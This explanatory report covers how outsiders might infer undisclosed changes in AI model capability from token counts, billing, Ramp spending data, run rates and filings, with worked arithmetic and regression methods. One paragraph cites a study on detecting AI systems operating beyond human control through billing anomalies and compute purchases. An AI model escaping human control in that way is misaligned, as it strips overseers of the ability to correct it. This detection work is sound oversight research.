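# Inferring AI capability changes from external usage and billing signals

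## How hidden changes in AI capability show up in usage and spending

An AI company runs its models on its own or rented computers and can alter the models at any time, while customers see only the answers. Outsiders can test a model to find out whether it has become better or worse. They can also look at how much text it processed, what customers paid and what the company earned. Economists do something similar when they estimate a country's factory output from its electricity consumption. The method assumes that people use and pay for a tool differently once it improves or deteriorates. But prices, holidays, accounting rules and much else also change what people use and pay.

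Capability here means what an AI system can do at a given level of reliability, not how much people use it. A capability change is undisclosed if the provider has not announced it by the time it takes effect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a broader category that includes any undisclosed change that materially affects what users see, such as a stricter safety filter, even if the underlying model can do exactly what it could before. A provider can change the model itself or the system around it, such as the standing instructions that precede every conversation or the rules that decide which model answers which request. Abraham and Bucknall examined the documentation of nine model developers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one covered by the company's safety evaluations.

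Nobody has a good count of how often undisclosed changes happen. The closest is *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which sent a tiny request every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (internet addresses at which companies serve models) and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three involved models whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, so the result tells us more about hosting companies than about the best-known commercial models. Providers announce when they will retire a model, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that changes in how they serve an unchanged model carry no date. Outsiders therefore have to work out when a change happened as well as whether it did.

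### Four kinds of undisclosed change

A provider can make a product worse, usually without meaning to. A cheaper or faster way of running a model may reduce quality, and so may a bug. In spring 2026, a bug in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning and, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, probably also used up customers' allowances faster. Customers keep using the product under the same name, so any trace of the decline would be a break in an existing series of usage or spending.

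A provider can also improve a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall show that the Chinese company DeepSeek made ten documented releases in nineteen months under the name "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, but a customer's own logs would have shown the same name throughout.

Companies sometimes test a new model under a masked name. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Optimus Alpha", a free trial model on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. It was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, not yet officially released. The model's usage figures were public from the start, but its maker's identity was hidden. Its usage series also started at zero under the new name, so there was no history to compare it with.

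Finally, a company may keep a stronger model for its own work, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it in April 2026. Customers do not use or pay for such a model, so their data cannot contain a direct trace of it. Outsiders can see at most indirect effects, such as the company suddenly shipping better products.

Where possible, sending a model questions and grading the answers gives better evidence than usage and billing data. But outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps internal, and nobody can go back and test the model that answered requests last March, although the bills from that month still exist. Six of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall examined also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly prohibit it.

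### Tokens, bills and run rates

Language models process text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Businesses mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which their software sends a request and receives the answer. The provider counts the tokens and charges a price per million. Demirer and colleagues list four kinds of tokens that providers meter. Prompt tokens are the text the customer sends, and completion tokens are the text the model returns. Cache tokens are parts of a prompt that the provider stored from an earlier request, usually billed at a steep discount. Reasoning tokens are the ones the model generates while working towards an answer.

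Customers usually pay for reasoning tokens without seeing them. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows a sample request with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives the July 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, as $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those rates, the sample request would cost about 1.4 cents, roughly 85 percent of it for reasoning the customer never saw. If a model starts reasoning for longer, the bill can therefore rise a great deal while the visible answers stay the same length.

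With a subscription, the customer pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot or coding tool, so heavier use within the plan's limit does not change the bill. When OpenAI cut API prices for two models in July 2026, it left subscription prices and quotas unchanged but counted use of those models less heavily against the quotas. Subscribers could then do more with no change in their bills.

Public figures for company revenue are often run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned far less over the past twelve months. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026 and cites reports that Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July.

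Capability needs its own scale, and forecasters can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI computes a single score for each model from 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability, so a high score on an easy benchmark counts for little. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* anchors the scale at 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, so 20 points is the distance between those two models.

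### From capability to revenue

Suppose a provider quietly improves a model. The improvement reaches the provider's revenue, if it does at all, along this chain:

capability → tasks worth attempting → requests → tokens → bills → revenue

Each step from capability to usage to spending also depends on something other than capability. Which tasks people think are worth attempting depends partly on what the model can do and partly on how familiar they are with it, because people take a long time to find uses for a tool that already exists. This is what You and Bye call diffusion, and they expect that AI revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

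Providers limit how many tasks become requests through rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send in a given time. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both adjusted their rate limits as newer models came to use far more tokens on long tasks. A tighter cap lowers the number of requests even if the model is as capable as before.

The number of tokens per request depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that a new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. The price per token stayed the same, but in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville examined OpenRouter usage that had moved from the old version to the new one and found that costs rose by 12 to 27 percent, except on short prompts. Part of any jump in Opus token counts at that point therefore came from a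 change in how text was counted.

Bills depend on token prices as well as token counts, and providers change prices for their own reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that series, by about 80 percent, so customers would have had to buy about five times as many tokens to keep OpenAI's revenue from it the same. Metering can also go wrong. In a thread titled *Gpt-5.6* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had models choose single chess moves reported being billed for 466,818 output tokens on a request whose record showed only 21,064 reasoning tokens and a four-character answer. Over two days, the user was charged about nine times as much for output as the true token counts warranted. OpenAI staff escalated the report but did not confirm a cause in the thread.

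Accounting rules then determine how much of a bill counts as revenue. According to You and Bye, when customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI records as revenue only the share the platform passes on, while Anthropic records the full price. The same sales would therefore appear as more revenue at Anthropic.

Even announced model releases may not show up in total usage. Demirer and colleagues marked 2025's major releases on a chart of OpenRouter's total token usage and saw no unusual departures from the rising trend, except after xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Many users switch from an older model to a newer one, as when the decline of Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched the uptake of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If an announced launch hardly changes the total, an unannounced improvement to one model probably won't either.

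### A better model can use fewer tokens

Capability changes are harder to infer from usage because an improvement can raise usage, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a customer gives a model 1,000 tasks a month and each task uses 20,000 tokens, for a total of 20 million. The provider then improves the model so that it needs only 10,000 tokens per task. If the customer still brings 1,000 tasks, usage halves to 10 million. If the improvement leads the customer to bring 2,000 tasks, usage is 20 million again, and at 3,000 tasks it is 30 million.

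Total tokens $T$ are the number of tasks $N$ times the tokens per task $k$:

$$T = N \times k$$

If $N$ is multiplied by $a$ and $k$ by $b$, the total $T$ is multiplied by $ab$, so it rises only when $a$ is greater than $1/b$. Someone who sees only $T$ cannot work out $a$ and $b$ separately, and a worse model can produce the same total as a better one. Suppose the original model gets worse, so that each task takes one and a half attempts on average, and the customer accepts the retries. The 1,000 tasks now use 30 million tokens, the same as 3,000 tasks on the improved model.

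Measurements of real models show that token usage can either fall or rise as capability improves. *OckBench* (2025) compares two models of the Qwen3.5 family on the same problems. The larger one solved 67.5 percent with an average of 26,200 tokens, while the smaller one solved 21.5 percent with 116,200. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested the same small Qwen model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 53.0 to 77.1 percent and average usage from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens, about 4.5 times as many. Token usage would therefore surge if a provider quietly improved its product by turning reasoning up, but might fall if it did so by switching to a more efficient model.

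A single release can raise some usage and spending signals while lowering others. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 often reached better results with fewer tokens and fewer retries. OpenRouter checked this against the requests of customers who had switched from GPT-5.4. The new model's answers were 19 to 34 percent shorter on prompts above 10,000 tokens, but 52 percent longer on prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Cost, adjusted for prompt length, rose by 49 to 92 percent, even where answers were shorter. An observer tracking output tokens on long prompts would have concluded that demand had fallen, while one tracking bills would have concluded that it had risen.

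Agents, programs in which a model works through a long task in many steps, make tokens per task even noisier. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Spending beyond a moderate level did not produce more correct solutions, and the expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), every model tested at several time limits scored higher and used more tokens when given more time. This does not conflict with the first study, because *OWE-Bench* deliberately varied the time limit, whereas Bai and colleagues compared chance variation between runs under the same settings. In both studies, spending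 is a poor guide to which models perform better. On the engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6 percent at $105 per attempt, while GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2 percent at $235.

### Who wants these inferences

Forecasters watch revenue because it measures how useful AI is to paying customers. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. You and Bye argue that much depends on what share of such growth comes from better models and what share comes from diffusion, which slows after a few years. Mistaking diffusion for progress is a forecaster's most serious error because it compounds. If revenue doubles each year, a forecast that it will triple each year will be more than three times too high after three years.

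A customer loses more by missing a deterioration than by investigating a false alarm. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a hypothetical travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores that instruction. No error message appears, and although satisfaction scores start to dip, weeks pass before anyone sees the pattern. If the business had investigated a false alarm instead, it would have had to run a round of tests.

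Regulators rely on published safety evaluations, so an undisclosed change can leave them with evidence about a system no longer in service. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring billing anomalies and purchases of computing power, among other signals. They accept that open sources alone cannot give high confidence, and see them partly as a way to build the case for access to closed records. If a suspicion leads only to a request for such records, overlooking a stronger model is worse for a regulator than making an unnecessary request. If it could lead to a penalty, a false accusation is worse than a missed change, and a rise or fall in token use is far too weak as evidence.

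## Collecting usage, price and revenue data and making them comparable

An outsider has about half a dozen data sources, each measuring something different. OpenRouter publishes counts of tokens used mostly by software developers, the payments company Ramp publishes what American businesses spend, and Google announces a token total that includes its own search engine. An analyst needs to know whose use each figure covers and how late it arrives before looking for a capability change in it. Comparing two figures also takes several conversions, and some of the corrections are larger than the changes the analyst is looking for.

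### Daily counts from OpenRouter and Azure

OpenRouter publishes counts of prompt tokens, completion tokens and requests for each model over the last 90 days. Anyone who wants a longer history has to save the pages as they appear or recover old copies from the Internet Archive. Demirer and colleagues did both, and their series goes back to July 2023, with gaps until a complete daily record begins in January 2025.

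OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, which is a small part of the market. Google (2025) reported that its own API was processing 7 billion tokens a minute that autumn, or about 100 trillion every ten days. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately young, startup-oriented developers of apps and websites. Demirer and colleagues found that programming made up nearly half of recent tokens at the time of their study, while technology and roleplay (conversations with invented characters) made up about 15 percent each. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) estimated from billing addresses that more than half of usage came from outside the United States.

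The breakdown by subject is weaker evidence than the token counts. OpenRouter classifies only about 0.25 percent of prompts, from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount, so a shift in programming's share could come from a change in who accepts the discount. Consistent labels begin in May 2025.

Fradkin (2025) notes in *Demand for LLMs* that OpenRouter has no data on people who use ChatGPT or similar products directly, and that some popular coding tools, such as Cursor, either do not use OpenRouter or do not disclose that they do. A few apps also account for much of its traffic. In one week of April 2025, the coding apps Cline and Roo Code together used about 550 billion tokens, roughly 30 percent of the total on a platform that was processing about 250 billion a day. If either app had changed its default model that week, the token counts for the old and new defaults would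 have shifted sharply even though neither model had changed.

Microsoft's cloud service Azure has richer records, and Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, had access to them. The records list the prompt, completion, cache and (where available) reasoning tokens each customer used with each model each day. An analyst can follow the same firm before and after a suspected change, which avoids the problem of apps joining or leaving. Azure also handled about as many tokens in the second quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did all year, probably for more established companies.

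The Azure series ends in June 2025, and Demirer and colleagues published their results that December. The series covers only models Azure sold at the time, which did not include Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot download the underlying records, so the data are more useful for studying how customers behave than for detecting a change as it happens.

### What businesses pay

Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly AI Index based on the transactions of more than 85,000 American businesses. It uses receipts and invoices to identify what each one bought. A business counts as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month, as 55.9 percent did in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) described this as more than half of all businesses, but the figure applies only to Ramp's customers. Ramp acknowledges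 that they are larger than most American firms, grow faster and adopt technology earlier. Software startups make up less than a tenth of Ramp's customers, so the bias is different from OpenRouter's. The index also misses free tools and AI subscriptions that employees buy on personal accounts.

Spending is much more concentrated than adoption. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports that 1 percent of firms account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In a sample of 85,000, that is at most 850 companies. The total could change noticeably if a few large customers renegotiated or switched supplier.

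Ramp's token data come from a smaller sample of customers that use its Token Spend Management product, which imports usage and bills from AI providers. Ramp warns that this sample does not represent all the AI spending it processes, though the results point in a similar direction. The token figures are weekly, so they are far better than the monthly index for dating a change. Ramp published the October 2026 index on November 11 in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), so the monthly index comes out about a week and a half after the month ends.

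Ramp also revises its past figures. After adding new AI vendors, Kharazian raised the estimates for the top 1 percent of spenders in every earlier period. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced changes in method and a sample of more than 70,000 firms, which has since grown by another 15,000. Someone who combines figures downloaded in spring with others downloaded in autumn may find a break caused by Ramp's changes. The remedy is to keep a dated copy of every release. The St. Louis Fed does this for official statistics in its ALFRED archive, which shows economic series as they stood on past dates.

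### Announcements, press reports and filings

Companies also announce token totals at events and on earnings calls. Google gives a figure for its API every quarter and occasionally a total for all its products. These figures come out within weeks, but Google rounds them heavily. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists 22 billion API tokens a minute for the second quarter of 2026 and nearly 32 billion for the third. Those figures suggest growth of 45 percent, but Google reported 40 percent.

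Run rates mostly come from press reports, which appear at irregular intervals. You and Bye warn against taking growth rates between individual reports literally, because the dates and amounts are too uncertain. The date matters a great deal when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's reported run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $65 billion at the end of July, or by about a third each month. At that pace, misdating a report by two weeks introduces an error of about 14 percent. Companies raising money also have a reason to disclose good numbers sooner than bad ones.

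Securities filings are slower but much more reliable, since a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Listed American companies generally report each quarter, within about six weeks of its end. Anthropic listed in November 2026, while OpenAI has postponed its listing until the first half of 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus showed that $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 was consumption-based (customers paid by the token), so most of its revenue moved with usage. But filings don't have to be this specific. Alphabet, Google's parent, has been listed for two decades, and Rijo found no figures in its latest earnings documents for the Gemini app's revenue or the number of paid AI subscribers.

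### When the tokenizer changes

Suppose a law firm has a model summarize the same volume of contracts every month, using 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which were the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, the firm pays $50 for input and $25 for output, or $75 in total. The provider then introduces a tokenizer that splits the same text into 40 percent more tokens. At the same prices, the firm now pays $70 for 14 million input tokens and $35 for 1.4 million output tokens, or $105 in total. Tokens and revenue have both risen by 40 percent, although the contracts and summaries are unchanged.

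An analyst who knows the ratio between the two tokenizers' counts can correct for the change by dividing every later count by that ratio, in this case 1.4. Running the same text through both tokenizers gives the ratio. Anthropic offers a standalone token-counting service for its models, and *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* describes a tool that the software developer Willison built to run the same text against several of them. An unannounced tokenizer change would show up there at once as a different count for the same text.

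OpenRouter avoids this problem by keeping a second token count, calculated the same way whichever model handles the request. It counts every four characters from the basic English set as one token, and every other character as a token by itself. If the provider's count rises relative to OpenRouter's, the tokenizer has probably changed.

For Opus 4.7, the actual increase was close to the 40 percent in the example, and often above the maximum Anthropic had given. Using OpenRouter's measure, Summerville found increases of 32 to 34 percent on prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42 to 45 percent on shorter ones. Summerville compared different requests before and after the change, so some of the increase could come from differences in the text. But Willison used the same text, one long set of instructions, and measured a larger increase of about 46 percent. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer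 Tax* describes a consensus among users that Anthropic had in effect raised the price by as much as 40 percent.

Yet bills rose by less than token counts. Summerville attributes this to caching, because many of the extra tokens were repeated text, which customers get at a 90 percent discount. The discount alone can't explain the gap, because if cached and uncached tokens both grow by a third, the bill also grows by a third. Something else about the requests must have changed after customers switched, such as the share of text that came from the cache or the average length of the answers. An analyst should therefore correct token counts with a ratio measured on text, not one inferred from bills.

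Even a perfect tokenizer correction would not have isolated a capability change in this release, because any count of output tokens that April would also have reflected other changes. Opus 4.7 reasoned for longer at higher effort settings, and Anthropic raised the default effort in Claude Code the day the model was released. But the model used tokens more efficiently than its predecessor in Anthropic's internal coding test.

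### Adding up different kinds of token

Opus 4.7 costs $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million fresh input tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens. Fifty cached tokens cost as much as one output token, but a token total counts them as fifty. Sources also break tokens down differently. Azure's records separate fresh input, cached input, reasoning and other output tokens. OpenRouter's public pages give prompt tokens and completion tokens, which include reasoning, and Google's announcements give only a total.

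Most of the tokens OpenRouter counts are input. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) analysed 90 days of its traffic and found that the median model produced 0.111 completion tokens for each prompt token, so output was about a tenth of the total. If a provider doubled the length of a typical model's answers, including the reasoning, without announcing it, an analyst would see completion tokens double but total tokens rise by only 10 percent.

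Agents push the balance further towards input because they resend the whole conversation at every step. Ding and colleagues write the length of the $N$th request as

$$L_N = S + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(p_i + o_i) + p_N$$

where $S$ is the standing instructions, $p_i$ is what the user or a software tool supplied at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the model's output at that step. Say the first request has 10,000 tokens and each later one has 1,000 more than the one before. Ten steps then take 145,000 input tokens and twenty steps take 390,000, so twice the steps need 2.7 times the input. In the researchers' own agent tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash took in an average of 122,331 tokens per request and put out 220. In OpenRouter's general traffic the same model averaged 2,517 in and 250 out. A few customers moving from chat to agents could raise a model's token count more than any plausible improvement in the model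 would.

Analysts usually combine the different kinds of token by cost, but the resulting average price can change for several reasons. Ramp reports a blended price, which is total spending divided by total tokens. For Anthropic it was 61 cents per million in the week ending October 23, 2026, an eighth of Opus 4.7's price for fresh input, because cached text and cheaper models bring the average down. Four weeks earlier the blended price had been 73 cents. The fall could reflect lower list prices, more caching or a move to smaller models. An analyst can check by applying the new prices to the old quantities of each kind of token. If the resulting bill is the same as the old one, the fall came from a change in the mix of tokens and models.

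That calculation needs a price for every kind of token. OpenRouter's published prices are reliable because they come directly from providers. But it began listing cache prices only recently, so nobody can use its pages to work out what customers who sent a lot of repeated text paid in 2024 and most of 2025.

Measuring usage in tokens and measuring it in dollars can give considerably different results. In those same four weeks, token use in Ramp's sample rose 37.1 percent, but spending rose only 8.9 percent. Anthropic's share of spending rose 9.2 percentage points, while its share of tokens rose 3.7. Most of the difference came from OpenAI, whose blended price had fallen 42 percent.

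### Free and flat-fee use

Billing data leave out most of the people who use AI. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, of whom about 50 million paid (Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*). If only the free version got worse, revenue would not immediately change. Token counts include free use, but they can also shift when providers change what they offer for free. In October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to its smallest current model, which would alter the number of tokens per free request even though every model was as capable as before.

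The number of paying subscribers is also hard to convert into tokens. Willison paid Anthropic and OpenAI $200 in one month for subscriptions, and his use of coding tools would have cost $2,180 at API prices. For a user like him, a dollar of subscription revenue represents about eleven times as many tokens as a dollar of API revenue. Light users get fewer tokens per subscription dollar. Usage therefore cannot be estimated from a company's revenue unless the company publishes the split between subscriptions and metered sales. That split also changes over time, as both companies have shifted enterprise plans towards metered prices.

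### Run rates, recognised revenue and cloud sales

Recognised revenue is what accounting rules allow a company to count for a completed period. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company recognises $100 a month. Multiplying January's cash receipts by twelve would give a run rate of $14,400 from that customer. Even without such mistakes, a run rate based on a single month varies with the length of the month. If a company's daily sales are steady, its February run rate is almost 10 percent below January's.

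Researchers can check press reports of Anthropic's revenue against the accounts in its prospectus. According to You and Bye, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If it rose smoothly, exactly tripling by the end of March and reaching $65 billion at the end of July, revenue from January to June would have been about $14 billion. The prospectus gives $16.3 billion. The press reports were therefore roughly right and, if anything, somewhat low. But an error of about $2 billion in half a year is much too large to isolate the effect of one model update.

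Sales through cloud platforms need another correction, because Anthropic records them gross (the full price) and OpenAI records them net (after the platform's cut). If customers buy $100 million of tokens through a platform that keeps $20 million, Anthropic records $100 million of revenue and OpenAI records $80 million. To compare the two, an analyst needs to know how much each company sells through cloud platforms and what share the platforms keep. The analyst can then either add the platforms' share to OpenAI's figure or subtract it from Anthropic's.

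The accounting choice also affects a single company's reported revenue growth. If those customers stopped using the platform and bought the same tokens directly, OpenAI's revenue from them would rise from $80 million to $100 million, while Anthropic's would stay at $100 million. Under net booking, revenue can therefore rise 25 percent with no change in use, price or capability. Adding up several companies' revenue can also count the same sale twice, because the cloud platform may report it too.

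### How much of Google's token growth is new use?

Google's chief executive announced in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up 6.7-fold from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. He presented tokens as a proxy for how widely people are adopting AI. Google's other figures give some idea of where the growth came from.

API customers used about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or 820 trillion a month, about a quarter of Google's total. Even if API traffic had been zero the year before, it could explain only 30 percent of the increase. At least 70 percent must have come from Google's own products and staff, assuming Google counts tokens the same way in both figures. The staff's share was probably small, because Google's internal developer tools were using just over 3 trillion tokens a day, around 3 percent of the total if Google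 includes them. In March they had used only half a trillion a day.

Much of the rest comes from features that people don't choose to use. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. If Google decides to show summaries for more searches, or to have the model read more web pages for each one, the token total rises even if no one sought out AI. Google does not publish token counts by product, so the size of this effect is unknown.

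Reasoning tokens may also explain much of the growth in token counts. Google's monthly total rose from 480 trillion to 980 trillion between May and June 2025. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* suggests that reasoning models were a large part of the cause, and cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. A few months later, when the total had reached 1.3 quadrillion, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* called the number mostly a measure of computing effort.

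Simple arithmetic shows that this explanation is possible, but not how much of the growth it covers. If requests used 17 times as many tokens in total after moving to the new model, moving requests that made up 6.5 percent of May's tokens would have produced June's figure without any extra use. But reasoning adds only output tokens. If output was a tenth of the total, as on OpenRouter, a 17-fold increase in output would make a whole request only 2.6 times as large. Google would then have had to move requests that made up 65 percent of May's tokens within a month, which is much harder to believe.

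Some evidence also points to real growth in use. Over the year to May 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to more than 900 million. Its daily requests rose more than sevenfold, at least as fast as Google's token total. The Decoder's objection is stronger for the jump in the summer of 2025 than for the year as a whole.

The API figure is more useful than the total for detecting capability changes. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) defines it as direct use by customers, which excludes AI Overviews and Google's own staff. The figure still combines every model and every kind of token, and it has only four values a year.

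### Which source could reveal which change

The table lists these sources alongside the kinds of undisclosed change an outsider might look for. "Same-name change" means a model gets better or worse without a new name.

| Source | Interval and delay | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's public counts | Daily, short delay | Same-name change in one model, if developers react; a new model on trial under a masked name | Chatbot users, subscribers, internal models |
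| Azure's firm-level records | Daily, but published months later | Same-name change, including longer reasoning for the same customer | Models Azure did not sell; anything after June 2025 |
| Ramp's token sample | Weekly | Sudden change in tokens or cost at one provider | Which model changed, unless Ramp publishes it; free use |
| Ramp's monthly index | Monthly, under two weeks | Large decline or improvement that makes businesses change provider | Small changes; heavier use under a flat fee |
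| Announced token totals | Quarterly or irregular | Very large shifts in use; internal deployment, if the company volunteers a figure | Individual models; the date of a change |
| Press reports of run rates | Irregular, uncertain dates | A lasting rise or fall in sales after a major change | Anything smaller than the reporting error |
| Securities filings | Quarterly, about six weeks | The same, with firmer amounts and sometimes metered sales separately | Short-lived declines; models that earn no revenue |

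## Estimating what usage and revenue would be without a capability change

An analyst can infer little from a jump in usage without estimating how much usage would have risen anyway. The expected path is the usage or revenue predicted for each period if capability had not changed. The residual is the difference between the observed value and the expected path. A hidden capability change would appear in the residual, but so would every other cause the analyst left out of the estimate.

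### Building the path one term at a time

The first term is the trend. Suppose a model's token usage grows by 3 percent a week, from 100 to 103 to 106.1. The weekly increases get larger, but the logarithm of usage rises by about 0.03 each week, so the analyst can fit a straight line to it. Most other causes also tend to change usage by a percentage, so logarithms suit them too. For example, if usage is 30 percent lower on Saturdays than on Tuesdays, the difference in logs stays the same even after usage grows tenfold.

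The analyst then adds a term for each known cause. For daily data, the regression is

$$\log Q_t = a + gt + w_{d(t)} + sS_t + hH_t - \varepsilon \log P_t + \sum_j b_j E_{jt} + u_t$$

Here $Q_t$ is the number of tokens on day $t$, $a$ is the starting level and $g$ is the daily growth rate. Each day of the week has its own adjustment, $w_{d(t)}$. $S_t$ equals 1 during school term and 0 otherwise, and $H_t$ equals 1 on public holidays and 0 otherwise. $P_t$ is the price and $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity, the percentage fall in quantity when price rises by one percent. Each $E_{jt}$ marks a dated event, such as a free trial, and $b_j$ is its effect. The residual is $u_t$. The analyst chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals, and the right-hand side without $u_t$ is then the expected path in logs.

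The variable for each event should match the event's timing. For a free trial, the variable equals 1 during the trial and 0 afterwards, whereas for a new sales channel it equals 1 from the opening onwards. For a change that reaches customers gradually, it should rise from 0 to 1 over the months the change takes.

The analyst should fit the regression to data from before the suspected change and then extend it forward. If the fit includes later weeks, the trend line steepens to follow the new data, which hides part of the change. The analyst should also list the events before looking at the residuals. AI companies announce something nearly every week, so someone who looks for an event after seeing a jump will usually find one.

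### Weekdays and school terms

AI use follows the working week, at least among developers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6.12 billion requests that one hosting platform received between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower at night and on weekends. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found a similar daily cycle in requests to open models, with a low between 6 and 8 a.m. and a peak between 3 and 4 p.m. People returned between 9 and 11 p.m. but sent fewer requests each, which suggests that automated jobs cause much of the daytime peak.

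Weekly usage patterns can differ between AI products, even when the users are students. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that use of one study assistant was highest on Tuesdays and lowest on Sundays. But according to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026), US prompts about classwork and homework rise on Sunday evenings. An analyst therefore has to estimate weekday adjustments separately for each product.

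Some published patterns can't supply those adjustments. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them on weekends. The study sampled about 144,000 conversations every day, however busy the day was, so its data show what people asked about but not how much they used Copilot.

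Weekly totals, which Aubakirova and colleagues used for OpenRouter, remove the effect of the day of the week on usage, but the analyst can then date a change only to the nearest week.

School terms affect some kinds of use more than weekdays do. Classwork prompts to OpenAI from the United States peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and fall by about 60 percent in summer, to a low of more than 180 million. The effect on total usage depends on how much of it is schoolwork. If schoolwork made up a tenth of messages at the peak, this drop alone would reduce the total by about 6 percent.

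A single variable for term time also misses changes in usage within a term. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that questions to university course assistants usually peaked before midterm and final exams and dropped during the autumn break. In an operating systems course, students asked few questions for most of the semester, then sent more than 600 at the pre-exam peak. For a product with many student users, the regression should include a separate variable for exam weeks.

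Model quality may also follow a weekly pattern. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Recurring daily and weekly patterns explained about 20 percent of the variation in its average score and moved the score by up to 14 points out of 100. They suspect that providers use less computation per request when their servers are busy, but they could not observe OpenAI's servers, and they tested only one model on one problem. If the pattern is real and affects usage, the weekday terms will include it as part of a normal week, and the residual will show only departures from the provider's usual pattern.

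### Why one year of data is not enough

Suppose usage is 100 in June and 90 in July. If there is no underlying growth, July's seasonal effect is a 10 percent drop. If usage is growing by 10 percent a month, it would have reached 110 in July without the seasonal effect, so that effect is an 18 percent drop. Both explanations fit the data because the analyst has only one observed change from which to estimate both growth and the seasonal effect.

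Data from a second July helps separate growth from seasonality, because both Julys have the same seasonal effect. If usage rises from 90 in the first July to 180 in the second, it has doubled in a year, or grown by about 6 percent a month. At that rate, usage would have risen from 100 in June to 106 in the first July without a seasonal effect. It was 90, so the seasonal effect relative to June was a fall of about 15 percent. This still assumes that growth was steady throughout the year and that the same kinds of people used the product in both summers.

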